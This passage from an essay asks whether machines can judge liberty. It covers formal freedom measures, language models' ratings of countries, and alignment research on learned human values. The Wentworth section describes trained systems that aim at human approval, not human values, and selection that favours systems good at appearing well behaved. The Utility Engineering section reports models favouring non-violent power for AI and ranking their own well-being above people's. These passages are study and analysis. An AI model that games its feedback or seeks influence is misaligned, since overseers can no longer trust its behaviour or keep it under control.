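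PhilosophyTutor compared "liberty" with "cold", and another commenter compared it with pornography. Both comparisons favour the classifier, but only temperature can be measured with an instrument. If a classifier calls a cup of tea at 60°C cold, an engineer can find the mistake with a thermometer, without asking for opinions. In 1964 Potter Stewart, a justice of the US Supreme Court, declined to define hard-core pornography and wrote "I know it when I see it". If two judges disagree about whether a film is pornographic, no measurement can settle it, and a classifier can at best describe the range of opinion.

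Liberty seems only partly measurable. Anyone can count closed newspapers and refused exit visas, but people disagree about how much each of them matters. Formal measures of freedom are attempts to put them on a common scale.

### Counting options

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu considered finite sets of options from which a person may pick one. They wanted to rank these sets by how much freedom of choice they offer, and they set three conditions:

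1. *Indifference between no-choice situations.* All sets with only one option offer the same freedom. Someone who can only take the train is no freer than someone who can only drive.
2. *Strict monotonicity.* Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two sets never changes how they compare.

Only one transitive ranking satisfies all three conditions, even though each condition seems harmless. It ranks sets by how many options they contain, with larger sets ranked higher. A ranking is transitive if a set that ranks above a second set also ranks above everything the second set ranks above.

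Suppose the options are a train, a blue car, and a red car that differs from the blue one only in its paint. Indifference implies that {train} and {blue car} offer equal freedom. If we add the red car to both, independence implies that {train, red car} and {blue car, red car} also offer equal freedom. Swapping options one at a time in this way shows that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom. Together with this result, monotonicity and independence imply that every larger set offers more freedom than every smaller one.

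Even the small case has the odd result that a commuter who can choose between two nearly identical cars counts as having exactly as much freedom as one who can choose between a car and a train. This follows from independence, which ignores that a red car gives someone who has only the train a new way to travel, but gives someone who has a blue car only another color.

A better measure would have to include how different the options are, and someone would have to supply that information. This is easy enough for a choice between a car and a train. But in Belfast in 1950, marrying a Catholic was enormously different from marrying a Protestant, and no physical description of the two weddings would have shown this. The formula is short because its inputs already contain the necessary understanding of society.

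The economist Amartya Sen objected that counting options also ignores how good they are, so it treats three dreadful options as offering as much freedom as three wonderful ones. Cote (2021), in the London School of Economics doctoral thesis *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, argues instead that better options make a person's freedom more valuable but do not increase it.

More careful measurement would not resolve this dispute. Cote contrasts it with disputes about inflation, in which economists agree that they want to measure how much prices have risen but disagree about how to average over goods. People who disagree about how to measure freedom disagree about what freedom is. Any programmer who met the 2014 challenge would therefore be taking a side in a philosophical argument, even if unknowingly.

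### Empowerment

Another formal measure comes from research on robots and artificial agents. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005 to score an agent by how much control its actions give it over what happens next, and called this empowerment. They treated the agent's actions as a message sent into the world and the agent's later observations as the message that comes back. Empowerment is the most information that could get through:

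E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the action and S is the resulting state, as far as the agent can observe it. I(A; S) is the number of bits of information the action carries about the state. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing between the actions.

If each action has only one possible result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A prisoner who can stay in the cell or go to the yard can reach 2 states, which gives 1 bit. A neighbour outside who can reach 16 places has 4 bits, because 2^4 = 16. Doubling the number of reachable states adds one bit.

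Empowerment measures only what an agent can reliably bring about. Suppose a prisoner may press any of 16 buttons, but a guard then draws lots to decide which of 16 doors opens. Any door can open, but the prisoner's choice of button doesn't change the odds, so the prisoner's empowerment is 0 bits. This is an advantage over counting options on paper, because many constitutions list rights that officials can grant or deny at whim.

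The programmer still has to decide which differences matter, because the two cars count as one option if the description of the final state leaves out their colour and as two if it includes it. A choice among sixteen flavours of ice cream also counts for more (4 bits) than the decision whether to marry (1 bit).

Manipulation is a worse problem. Suppose two women each have the same 16 doors in front of them, but an authority has raised one of them to always want door seven. The formula gives both women 4 bits because it considers every way they might choose, regardless of how they actually do. Measuring the information in their actual choices instead would give the woman raised to want door seven a score of 0, because she always does the same thing. But a woman who had thought about the doors for years and freely settled on door seven would also score 0. Neither calculation includes where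 the wish came from, which self-direction depends on.

The score also stays at 4 bits if a ruler could lock the doors at any moment but happens to leave them open. Cote has constructed a measure for such cases, which the thesis presents as the first of its kind. It accounts for how robust each option is, meaning how much the world would have to change before the option disappeared. An option that disappears as soon as one powerful man changes his mind counts for less than one that would survive a change of government. To use such a measure, someone has to say how far apart two possible worlds are, which again requires a good deal of judgment about people and institutions.

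### Two boxes and two careers

In the 2014 discussion, a commenter dealt with manipulation directly by informally defining people who want freedom as those who want to avoid having other agents "optimize" them, unilaterally and for those agents' own purposes. Someone then asked whether a person is free if they choose without coercion, but another party always knows what they will choose and can arrange the world to determine it.

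PhilosophyTutor thought that arranging someone's circumstances to determine their choice interferes with their freedom only in some cases. If someone offers you a box with $5 or a box with $500,000, they know which one you will take and have set up the facts that settle your choice, but you still seem free. If a superhuman AI secretly adjusts your surroundings so that you become a plumber instead of a blogger, it does seem to interfere with your freedom. PhilosophyTutor suggested that the difference is partly in how transparent the dealings are. A reply asked whether anyone could describe the difference in enough detail to define liberty safely.

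Counting options doesn't help here, because both cases offer two options and 1 bit of empowerment. Transparency helps more, but it isn't enough. The authority in the comfortable, controlled society might publish a full account of how it shapes children's wishes, and the children would grow up to read it with approval.

Another difficulty is that a superintelligence would know how each of its actions affects what people choose. One commenter concluded that this knowledge would make coercion unavoidable. The reply was that deliberately steering people is different from doing something for another reason and having them react to it. This distinction is sensible, and courts rely on similar ones, but it depends on the machine's intent, so a program given only a description of the society could not apply it.

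### Asking people what they would trade

PhilosophyTutor also proposed to measure liberty by survey. To compare very different illnesses, health economists ask people questions such as how many years with sight would be as good as ten years without it. If the answer is eight, a year without sight counts as 0.8 of a healthy year. PhilosophyTutor wanted to ask many suitably educated people which freedoms they consider important and what they would accept in exchange for each one. The answers would show how much weight people put on each freedom.

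PhilosophyTutor proposed the survey in reply to a commenter who doubted that people could generally agree on any measure of liberty. To set aside differences in wealth and status, the commenter imagined an upper-middle-class person from Iran, Russia or China comparing their life with that of a Westerner of similar means. The commenter thought this person might well not say that the Westerner had more of what people value. PhilosophyTutor agreed that liberty has several dimensions, since a country could have little press freedom but a lot of freedom to own guns, and offered the survey as a way to combine them.

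The survey would probably produce usable weights for people like its respondents. But people adapt to what they have. Patients who have lived with a disability for years often rate their lives higher than healthy people expect to in the same condition. In the comfortable society, people might give up the right to choose a career in exchange for very little, because the authority has shaped the wishes behind their answers. Asking only educated outsiders would avoid this, but would give whoever selects them a great deal of influence.

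Prices for separate freedoms don't add up properly either. A free press, independent courts and the right to assemble protect one another, so someone might sell any one of them fairly cheaply while keeping the other two. Losing all three is much worse than the sum of those prices would indicate, and a ruler could buy them one at a time. A person who never reads the news might also sell press freedom for $100, even though the neighbours depend on it. In Cote's terms, the price reflects what a freedom is worth to one person, not how much freedom anyone has.

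Even with perfect weights for each freedom, most of the work of measuring liberty would remain. Someone could know that press freedom matters twice as much as the freedom to own guns without knowing how free the press is in a particular country.

### From novels to real countries

Hairyfigment objected that PhilosophyTutor's argument moved, without saying so, from comparing two fictional worlds to having a general ability to judge liberty. A novelist can tell readers what the secret police do and what everybody is thinking, and can invent societies that might never work. Sci Phi Journal's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) complains that science fiction habitually gives technologically advanced civilisations archaic social structures, as Frank Herbert does in *Dune*, where extended clans fight one another under an emperor.

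PhilosophyTutor asked whether it would help to use North Korea and New Zealand, or the world in 1814 and the world in 2014, since nobody designed these to be easy to examine. It does help. North Korea's government hides a great deal from outsiders, and people still manage to work out that its citizens lack access to information and a real choice between different lives. (Another commenter thought that defining liberty leads to the question of free will, which they considered an illusion. PhilosophyTutor replied, reasonably, that one can compare these two countries without settling that.)

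The pair is also too easy because New Zealand is much richer, so a machine that ranked countries by income would get the right answer without any concept of liberty. Ghana and Qatar are a better pair because Qatar is far richer, but the American organisation Freedom House has long classed Ghana as free and Qatar as not free.

The two years are harder to compare than the two countries. In 1814 slavery was legal in much of the Americas, and almost no women anywhere could vote. But no government in 1814 could follow a citizen's movements and letters as closely as many could in 2014.

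### How language models rate countries

Political scientists already rate real countries in detail. The largest such project, Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), asks experts on each country, for example, how many of its major newspapers and broadcasters routinely criticise the government. The experts choose from a scale of worded answers, and a statistical model combines their choices. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) put 54 of these questions to two language models for each of 171 countries. They gave the models the questions, the scales and the country's name, but no examples and no definition of democracy or freedom.

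For each country, Weidmann and colleagues compared each model's 54 answers with V-Dem's. The average correlation was 0.64 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.50 for Meta's Llama-3.1 70B, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. GPT-4o's answers were too pessimistic for about 80% of the countries, and Llama's were too optimistic for about 97%. The average error was 0.28 of a step for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Llama, on scales with only a few steps.

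Both models' answers were close to the experts' for countries where the experts agreed with one another, such as Denmark and Switzerland. They were least accurate for countries where the experts disagreed, which tended to be poorer and less democratic. Averaging the two models' answers cancelled most of the error, but only because one model's happened to be too pessimistic and the other's too optimistic. Nobody could have known that without the experts' answers.

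These correlations show that the models have a fair amount of information about which freedoms are stronger and weaker in each country. They don't show how well the models would do on PhilosophyTutor's task of identifying the freer of two countries. The paper also doesn't report how well a single expert would agree with the combined rating, so it is unclear how good 0.64 is.

The models may also have been recalling old ratings instead of judging each country. Weidmann and colleagues used ratings for 2023, which V-Dem released after both models' training data ended, but ratings for earlier years were public, and most countries change little in a year. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the test with 53 of the questions and newer models. They found that every model did worse where V-Dem's rating had changed since the previous year, as one would expect if the models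 relied partly on old ratings.

The newer models did little better than the old ones. The average correlation was 0.63 for GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, and 0.59 for the openly available Qwen3.8-27B. The best result was 0.68, from JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. GPT-4o scored 0.63 when Denney and DiGiuseppe recalculated its result. The newer models might even have had an advantage, since they were trained after the 2023 ratings came out. But Luna is far from OpenAI's most capable model and gave scores without explaining them, so a stronger model with time to reason might do better.

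Ratings over time are closer to PhilosophyTutor's comparison of 1814 with 2014. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) draws on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that liberty needs both a strong state and a society strong enough to restrain it. Language models' scores for the power of society rose and fell with V-Dem's index of civil society in China (a correlation of 0.89) and France (0.87), but not in the United States (−0.10). V-Dem's American scores barely change, so there is little variation to correlate with. The paper treats the results as agreement with experts whose views were probably in the models' training data, not as independent evidence of accuracy.

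V-Dem rated the power of the *state* in Iran in the 1880s near the top of the scale, while the models rated it low. The V-Dem indicator covers only authority over territory, whereas the models rated the state's capacity in general, so both ratings could be right. This again illustrates Cote's point that a disagreement about a measurement can be a disagreement about what to measure.

The models' errors follow a clearer pattern on the narrower subject of press freedom. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' ratings with the World Press Freedom Index, which covers 180 countries. All six models rated most countries as less free than the index does, with the share ranging from 71% for DeepSeek to 97% for ChatGPT. The gap was widest for the freest countries.

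Loaiza and colleagues suspect that this comes from the training text, because journalists in free countries can publish complaints about threats to the press and journalists in unfree countries often can't. If so, this weakness of learning from text extends beyond press freedom, because the more completely a government silences criticism, the fewer examples of its repression a model will read. However, the study did not test this explanation, and a rater who avoided the top of the scale would produce a similar pattern.

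Five of the six models also rated their home country higher than their ratings of other countries would predict. The Chinese model DeepSeek rated China nearly 20 points above the index on a 100-point scale. Anyone who relied on a model to recognise an unfree society would need to know who had trained it and where.

PhilosophyTutor expected computers to make useful sense of words like "liberty", as well as drive cars, before anyone built strong AI. The models broadly support this forecast, although no one has shown that they judge new cases as well as they recall famous ones. A test of their judgment could describe an invented, unnamed country and change one fact at a time.

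V-Dem's questions might do surprisingly well in such a test, even though hardly any of them concern how people came to have their wishes. In a society where no journalist ever wants to criticise the government, the number of outlets that criticise it is zero, and the country gets the lowest score. (A ruler who knew about the question could, of course, arrange for some criticism.)

### Whether the people of the Culture are free

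A test also needs correct answers, and people can reasonably dispute even PhilosophyTutor's original example, in which the Culture is freer than the world of *1984*. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy". If liberty means non-interference, the Culture's citizens have more of it than anyone alive, because they have almost no laws and can go nearly anywhere and refuse nearly anything.

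But they live among Minds that are far more powerful and control everything they depend on, including the air. The Minds rarely interfere, but they can. Someone who commits a murder gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them to make sure they never do it again. Minds could easily read people's thoughts and refrain mainly because it is bad manners. In the novel *Excession*, one ship does it anyway. Other ships shun it, but its victims have no way to stop it.

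Sparrow's argument about friendly superintelligence closely fits Banks's machines, although it concerns real ones. On the republican account, citizens' ultimate check on a government is their power to overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow argues that even a machine that asked people what they wanted and then did only that would still be listening by choice. It would dominate people even if it never wanted to harm them. They would be free only if it could not act against them, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

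A defender of the Culture could say that its citizens vote on important matters, that they can leave, and that the Minds monitor one another. Voting is the weakest of these defences, because the result counts only as long as the Minds respect it. Monitoring is a better defence, since a citizen with a grievance might find a Mind to take their side, but this protection depends on the goodwill of other Minds.

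Pettit's informal check for domination, the "eyeball test", is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Banks's characters would pass, because they happily argue with Minds and tease drones. But the test depends on people generally having an accurate sense of how much power others have over them, and people who have been safe for thousands of years may have lost that sense.

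On this account, the Culture may not even be freer than the society of *1984*. Orwell's ruling party needs cameras, informers and months of torture to change one man's mind, while one of the Culture's Minds could presumably change a billion minds in an afternoon. A measure based only on the power to interfere would therefore rank the Culture as less free. Cote's approach would probably rank it as freer, because it considers the options people have as well as how secure those options are, and Orwell's characters have hardly any options.

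Most readers answer "the Culture." A machine that answers "the Culture, unless you mean freedom from a master" has understood the question better than one that simply agrees with them, but a test scored against the majority's answer would give it no extra credit.

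## What learning systems picked up about human values

The 2014 commenters argued about what programmers would have to write before a machine could judge liberty. GPT-4o rated the freedoms of real countries fairly well without anyone having written a definition of liberty into it. Once systems learned from human writing, the question became what they pick up about human values and whether they represent it in a form people can find and use.

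### Why a predictor might need the concept

In August 2020 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a reason to expect learning systems to pick up a great deal about human values. His post *Alignment By Default* starts with a case in which prediction does not produce a usable concept. A computer that simulated every molecule in a group of people could predict whatever they do, so the simulation would contain everything there is to know about their values. But it would contain this information only in the way that their bodies do. To use it, someone would have to say which arrangements of molecules amount to wanting something, and the simulation wouldn't help with that. Wentworth calls this "pointing" to the values and thinks it is harder than learning them.

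A molecular simulation of a forest has no part that stands for "tree", but neural networks trained only to predict their data often do. That part may be a single neuron or a particular pattern across a few neurons. Wentworth explains that a real network cannot keep track of every molecule, so it keeps summaries that help with predictions elsewhere. The exact position of a molecule in a trunk makes no detectable difference a mile away, but knowing that the thing is a tree gives you information about the other trees there. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it sums up whatever matters at a distance, more or less regardless of how one defines "distance".

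Wentworth thought that "human" was as natural an abstraction as "tree", and that people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. To the objection, which readers of Yudkowsky might raise, that human values are a heap of evolutionary accidents, he replied that trees are too, and one concept still sums them up. He gave about a 70% chance that many kinds of system trained to predict would end up with a simple internal concept of human values. In terms of the inequality for program lengths, he thought that c, the instruction that extracts the part from the whole, would probably be short even in a system with no labelled switches.

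Wentworth later explained that he was much surer about the things people's values refer to, such as trees, cars and other people, than about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures. In the case of liberty, a network could need the concepts "guard", "door" and "prisoner" to predict a story without needing a liberal philosopher's way of weighing them.

Having a simple concept of human values would not make the machine pursue them. Wentworth imagined engineers giving a second system access to the predictor and training it on feedback about what people want. The feedback would be imperfect, because people approve of some things that only look good. The new system could score well by using the predictor's concept of human values, or by modelling how the feedback was produced, mistakes included. In the second case, it would aim at approval. It would use the predictor's concept only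 if the feedback were good enough to favour human values over other targets but too noisy for the system to model how it was produced. Wentworth warned that no such level of noise may exist. He also expected engineers to try several training objectives and keep the systems that seemed to behave well, which would favour systems that are good at appearing well behaved.

Wentworth put the chance of success at this stage at 10–20%, assuming the machine had the concept. He put the chance of the whole path succeeding at about 10% in the short term and about 5% in the long run. So he expected that a machine would have the concept but probably not be guided by it.

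### What people's values refer to

Later that year, in *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth described a difficulty that remains even if a machine understands people well. People mostly value things they believe to be out in the world, rather than their own impressions. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, and would not be satisfied with a pleasant illusion. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a machine should do for this person.

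Some people value liberty because they think free choices have no prior causes, so they may value something that doesn't exist. If every choice does have causes, a machine meant to respect these people's values has to decide what they would accept instead, and their concept of liberty doesn't determine the answer.

Wentworth argues that human values are a function of "latent variables", things a person infers from what they see and hear but doesn't observe directly. These variables are part of the person's model of the world. A machine that adopts that model will also adopt its errors and predict badly. If the machine uses a better model of its own, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to the person's variables. Soares's diamond-making machine lost track of its goal when its own model improved, and the same problem can arise between a person's model and a machine's.

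In his main example, people rank possible worlds using pictures a machine shows them. Some of these worlds contain a genocide, but people notice it only when the pictures happen to include news reports of mass graves. They rank those worlds low, and the machine may infer that people prefer genocides to go unreported. People could rank the machine's *actions* instead, but they cannot foresee all the consequences, and some actions may depend on concepts they don't have, as genetic engineering would have for a medieval farmer.

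Some values also don't show in behaviour. You may care whether a stranger abroad is free even though nothing you do will affect it, so your choices can't reveal how much you care. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem: people care about much more than their actions can show, so a machine has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

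### One choice and two opposite wishes

Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the post about siren worlds, had already found a deeper problem with learning values from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function combined with a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants to take it. The planner, which contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes, turns those numbers into behaviour. The machine has to work out both from the behaviour alone.

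Suppose that a woman in the comfortable, controlled society comes to an open border and crosses it. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of crossing | Value of staying | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational and wants to leave. | 1 | −1 | She takes the higher number. |
| She is anti-rational and wants to stay. | −1 | 1 | She takes the lower number. |
| She has no wishes. | 0 | 0 | She always crosses. |

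A machine built to satisfy her wishes would keep the border open under the rational explanation and close it under the anti-rational one. If she has no wishes, it can do nothing for her. Watching her for longer would not settle which explanation is right. If she later turned down an assigned job, married a partner of her own choosing and voted against the authority, the machine could still explain those choices as anti-rational by reversing the numbers assigned to her options and supposing that she always picks the lower one.

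Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour given that reward function. The proof is one line long, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour anyway. As a result, if a machine assumes nothing about how rational a person is, then whatever it does, there is a reward function she might have on which its mistake is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

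Most people would reject the anti-rational explanation because it is needlessly complicated. But it isn't. Take the shortest program for the rational explanation, put one minus sign in front of the reward function and another in front of the planner, and you have a program for the anti-rational one that is hardly any longer. By Armstrong and Mindermann's measure the two are about equally simple. (One could reply that "hardly any longer" still counts for something. Under the weighting in AIXI's formula, ten extra bits make an explanation about a thousand times less likely. But which of the two comes out shorter may depend on the programming language.)

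A preference for simple explanations of people's behaviour favours some very bad ones. For example, a machine might infer that people want to do exactly what they do at each moment and always succeed, so a man who gambles away the rent wanted to lose it. The program for this explanation needs little more than a description of his behaviour. A sensible explanation must also specify which of his actions were mistakes and how large they were. Even one well-known bias takes a lot of detail to describe. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the bad explanations are close to the shortest possible, provided the programming language is reasonable. They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible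 explanation is longer.

People judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not get these beliefs from observation alone.

If the woman at the border wrote that she wants to choose her own work, a language model still couldn't tell from that what she values, because writing is behaviour too, and an anti-rational woman who wanted to stay would write the same sentence. But to predict human writing, the model has to predict how people explain one another, and they hardly ever say that a gambler wanted to be ruined. It can therefore learn the shared assumptions as facts about what people say. Wentworth's argument holds in this form, but the people who build the machine must still decide whether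 to trust those assumptions, since no amount of data can settle that question.

### The ETHICS test

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020), published in the same month as Wentworth's first post, introduced ETHICS, a test of how well language models predict ordinary moral judgments. It has more than 130,000 examples on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. Paid workers wrote most of them, and other workers labelled them again so that the researchers could drop any that caused much disagreement. In one example, someone asks a friend to walk the dog. The model has to recognise that it is reasonable to refuse because the dog had a walk half an hour ago, but not because the neighbours neglect their own dog.

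The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, scored 71.0% on average, and 47.9% on a harder version filtered to remove superficial clues. Guessing would have scored 24.2%. GPT-3 scored 39.3% and 32.3%, but it was given only a few examples of each task, while the other models were trained on thousands.

A comparison of RoBERTa-large and BERT-large bears directly on Wentworth's argument. The two models have the same design, but RoBERTa-large was trained on roughly ten times as much text before either was trained on moral labels. After training on the same labels, RoBERTa-large averaged 68.0% and BERT-large 56.1%. Better training in text prediction helped the model learn more from the labels, as one would expect if it had already formed some of the relevant concepts.

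Those concepts were still poor. When Hendrycks and colleagues had RoBERTa-large rate how pleasant various situations were, it gave 15.2 to winning $100,000 but 14.9 to winning $101,000. It also rated the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a severe car accident. The models were bad at telling contentious cases from clear ones. ETHICS does not test whether a model can judge if a society is free. Most of the models had also been trained on ETHICS labels, so the scores mainly show that the networks held information that such training could bring out.

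A change in research practice gives some idea of the progress since then. In 2020 people wrote the answers that the models had to match, but by 2026 researchers were having language models write and mark the examples.

### Looking inside the network

A model's answers alone cannot show whether it has a concept or has only learned to produce suitable sentences. Researchers therefore also examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, on those numbers. If the probe can identify passages about courage, then the activations contain information about courage that a simple rule can extract, though the network itself may not use it.

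In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten values in six openly available models with three to nine billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote abstract descriptions of each value and scored every word or word piece for relevance, from 0 to 6. Each probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to those scores. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to stories, including one about curiosity in which children find a hidden diary and spend hours deciphering it, and the word "curiosity" never appears. In all six models, the stories about a value activated the probe for that value more strongly than they activated the other nine. The same was true of passages in which someone reasons their way to a decision.

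This is good evidence that the information can be decoded, and it would be hard to explain if the probes detected only the names of the values. However, GPT-4o also wrote some of the stories, so a probe might partly respond to GPT-4o's habits. Other stories came from sources such as Wikipedia and CNN, and when Zhang and colleagues asked leading models from three companies to rate the stories, the ratings agreed well with the probes.

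Zhang and colleagues used steering to test whether the information affects what a model does. While the model read, they added a multiple of the direction defined by a probe's weights to its activations. This changed which stories the model judged relevant to a value and which of two actions it chose in a dilemma, but not its judgments about abstract descriptions of the value. They suggest that the abstract concept works as a stable anchor. A simpler explanation may be that a paragraph defining curiosity is so plainly about curiosity that steering can hardly change the model's judgment, whereas the story tests excluded cases in which the model was already nearly certain.

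Steering is stronger evidence that a model uses the information, but it is not conclusive, because pushing a model along a direction can change its output even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction. Removing the direction and checking whether the model's judgments got worse would be more convincing.

Liberty was not one of the ten values. The nearest was individualism, which differs from liberty because a devoted member of a monastery may not be individualistic but can still be free to leave. Self-direction, meaning independent thought and action, is closer. It is one of the human values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. It belongs to a group called openness to change, which lies opposite conservation, the group that includes conformity and tradition. *Steering Geometry* (September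 2026) compares the directions that steer language models towards different values, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Compatible values had high similarity and conflicting values had low or negative similarity, similar to the pattern on Schwartz's circle.

So the models' information about values is organised, with independence and conformity set apart from each other. A network might learn this arrangement from which words appear together in ordinary prose, since people who praise tradition tend to praise obedience in the same paragraph. The finding does not show that a model uses the arrangement to judge whether a contented population is free.

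### Choices between outcomes

Another approach is to ask models what they would prefer and see whether the answers hang together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to pick one of the two. The researchers put each question in both orders and then fitted a statistical model in which every outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

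P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difference between the averages equals the combined spread in the denominator, for example, the model picks x about 84% of the time.

A set of values like this cannot describe a chooser with circular preferences, who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would make a quarter of all triples circular. For the largest models, the share was below 1%. Probes could also predict an outcome's fitted value from the network's activations, and did so better in larger models.

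Preferences can be consistent without being human. A machine that always chose the outcome that comes first alphabetically would be perfectly consistent. The fitting also assumes that a model picks what it prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann's minus signs apply here too, so the same answers would also fit a model that has the opposite values and always picks the option it likes least.

It is harder to tell whether models act on these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a Boston museum, and compared the answers with the fitted values. The largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the same ranking underlies both kinds of answer, though in both cases the model only produced text, and its answers had no consequences.

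Some of the rankings were unpleasant. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the same model might deny valuing one country's people above another's, so its statements about human equality alone would give readers the wrong idea of how it chooses.

One result concerns liberty more directly. The researchers scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. Larger models tended to reject power that depends on physical force, but models of every size moderately favoured other kinds of power. A ruler who dislikes violence but doesn't object to influence would suit the comfortable society well, though on Pettit's account his gentleness would not make its people any freer.

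### Values in ordinary conversations

In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, studied how the company's Claude models behave in ordinary conversations with users rather than in forced choices. They took 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer required judgment. Another Claude model then listed the values that each answer expressed, and found 3,307 distinct values in total. Human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with 98.8% of the labels.

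The values Claude expressed most often were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. It also expressed several forms of liberty, including patient autonomy in discussions of health care, team autonomy at work and learner autonomy in education. "Human agency" was the value most strongly associated with conversations about the ethics and governance of technology.

Of the three kinds of evidence, only this one shows no more than suitable words. Huang and colleagues judged the values from the text of Claude's answers, and they say that conversations alone cannot fully reveal what lies underneath. Much of the text may also repeat the user's values. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value about 20% of the time. When it strongly resisted the user, that figure fell to 1.2%, and Claude was more likely to state its own values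 openly. Refusals are therefore more informative than agreement, but they made up just 3% of the conversations.

Human agency is also an easy value to mention when the subject is AI governance. It would be stronger evidence if a father asked for help managing his adult daughter's bank account, without mentioning freedom, and Claude raised the daughter's freedom itself. Claude's answers also reflect more than training to predict text, because Anthropic trains its models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The study can't separate what the models learned from human writing from what their developers added afterwards.

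### Wording, language and culture

RoBERTa-large gave the sentence "My cup is half full" a score of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a score of −1.7. If a machine's judgment of a society changed as easily with wording, whoever wrote the description could decide the verdict. Researchers deal with this mostly by averaging. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with its options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always replied "A" would count as indifferent. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) puts 242 survey questions to models and uses the probability of each possible answer, rather than just the answer given, to calculate a score on each of ten Schwartz values. These averages describe a model's general leaning quite well, but a machine in use usually gets only one description in one wording.

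Unstable answers don't prove that a model lacks the concept. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions, but this doesn't mean that those people have no values.

Cultural skew is harder to remove by averaging, because it may affect all the wordings at once. The people who wrote and labelled the ETHICS examples were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. Indian annotators agreed with 93.9% of the labels on everyday morality, but Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen these cases because they were uncontroversial. Huang and colleagues included conversations in other languages but summarised the values in short English keywords, which may hide distinctions that English doesn't make.

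Asking in another language does not reliably fix this skew. In an earlier study that Esin Durmus led at Anthropic, a model's answers to international survey questions were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating a question did not necessarily bring the answer closer to the views of that language's speakers. The skew also doesn't always favor the developer's home country. Most models' press freedom ratings did, but GPT-4o made choices that put a lower value on American lives than on Chinese and Pakistani ones.

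A model may have a usable concept of liberty that reflects only some people's views. Armstrong and Mindermann mention research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People who differ in that way could also disagree about whether a young man who enters the profession his parents chose has been coerced, and a model that learned mainly from one side would tend to reproduce that side's judgment.

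### Evidence about likely machines

None of these studies tested liberty by itself; the closest values they tested were self-direction, individualism and autonomy. But they consistently found organised information about abstract values in networks of very different sizes from several companies. No programmer defined these values for the networks, and small probes can find the information. This strongly supports the forecast that an AI trained on human writing will represent something like liberty, although writers were already arguing in 2023 about how much GPT-4's grasp of human values proved.

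It is less clear why learning systems contain information about human values. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences resemble one another more closely, and suspect that overlapping training data is responsible. Capable networks would also form similar concepts if Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is correct. Models trained on very different text, such as those limited to texts from before 1914, could help decide between the two explanations. If their concept of an unfree society resembled a modern model's, shared data would explain less of the resemblance.

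These studies cannot show that general ability requires the concept, because every model in them was trained on an enormous amount of text about people. Wentworth's argument does not establish necessity either, because it depends on limited capacity. A network forms the concept of a tree because it cannot track every molecule. With unlimited computing power, a machine could run his molecular simulation, test each available action in it and take the one that led to the most reward. It would predict exactly when people would resist or escape. The simulated molecules would contain the facts about their freedom, but no part of the machine would represent liberty or need to.

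## Whether a system that understands liberty will act on it

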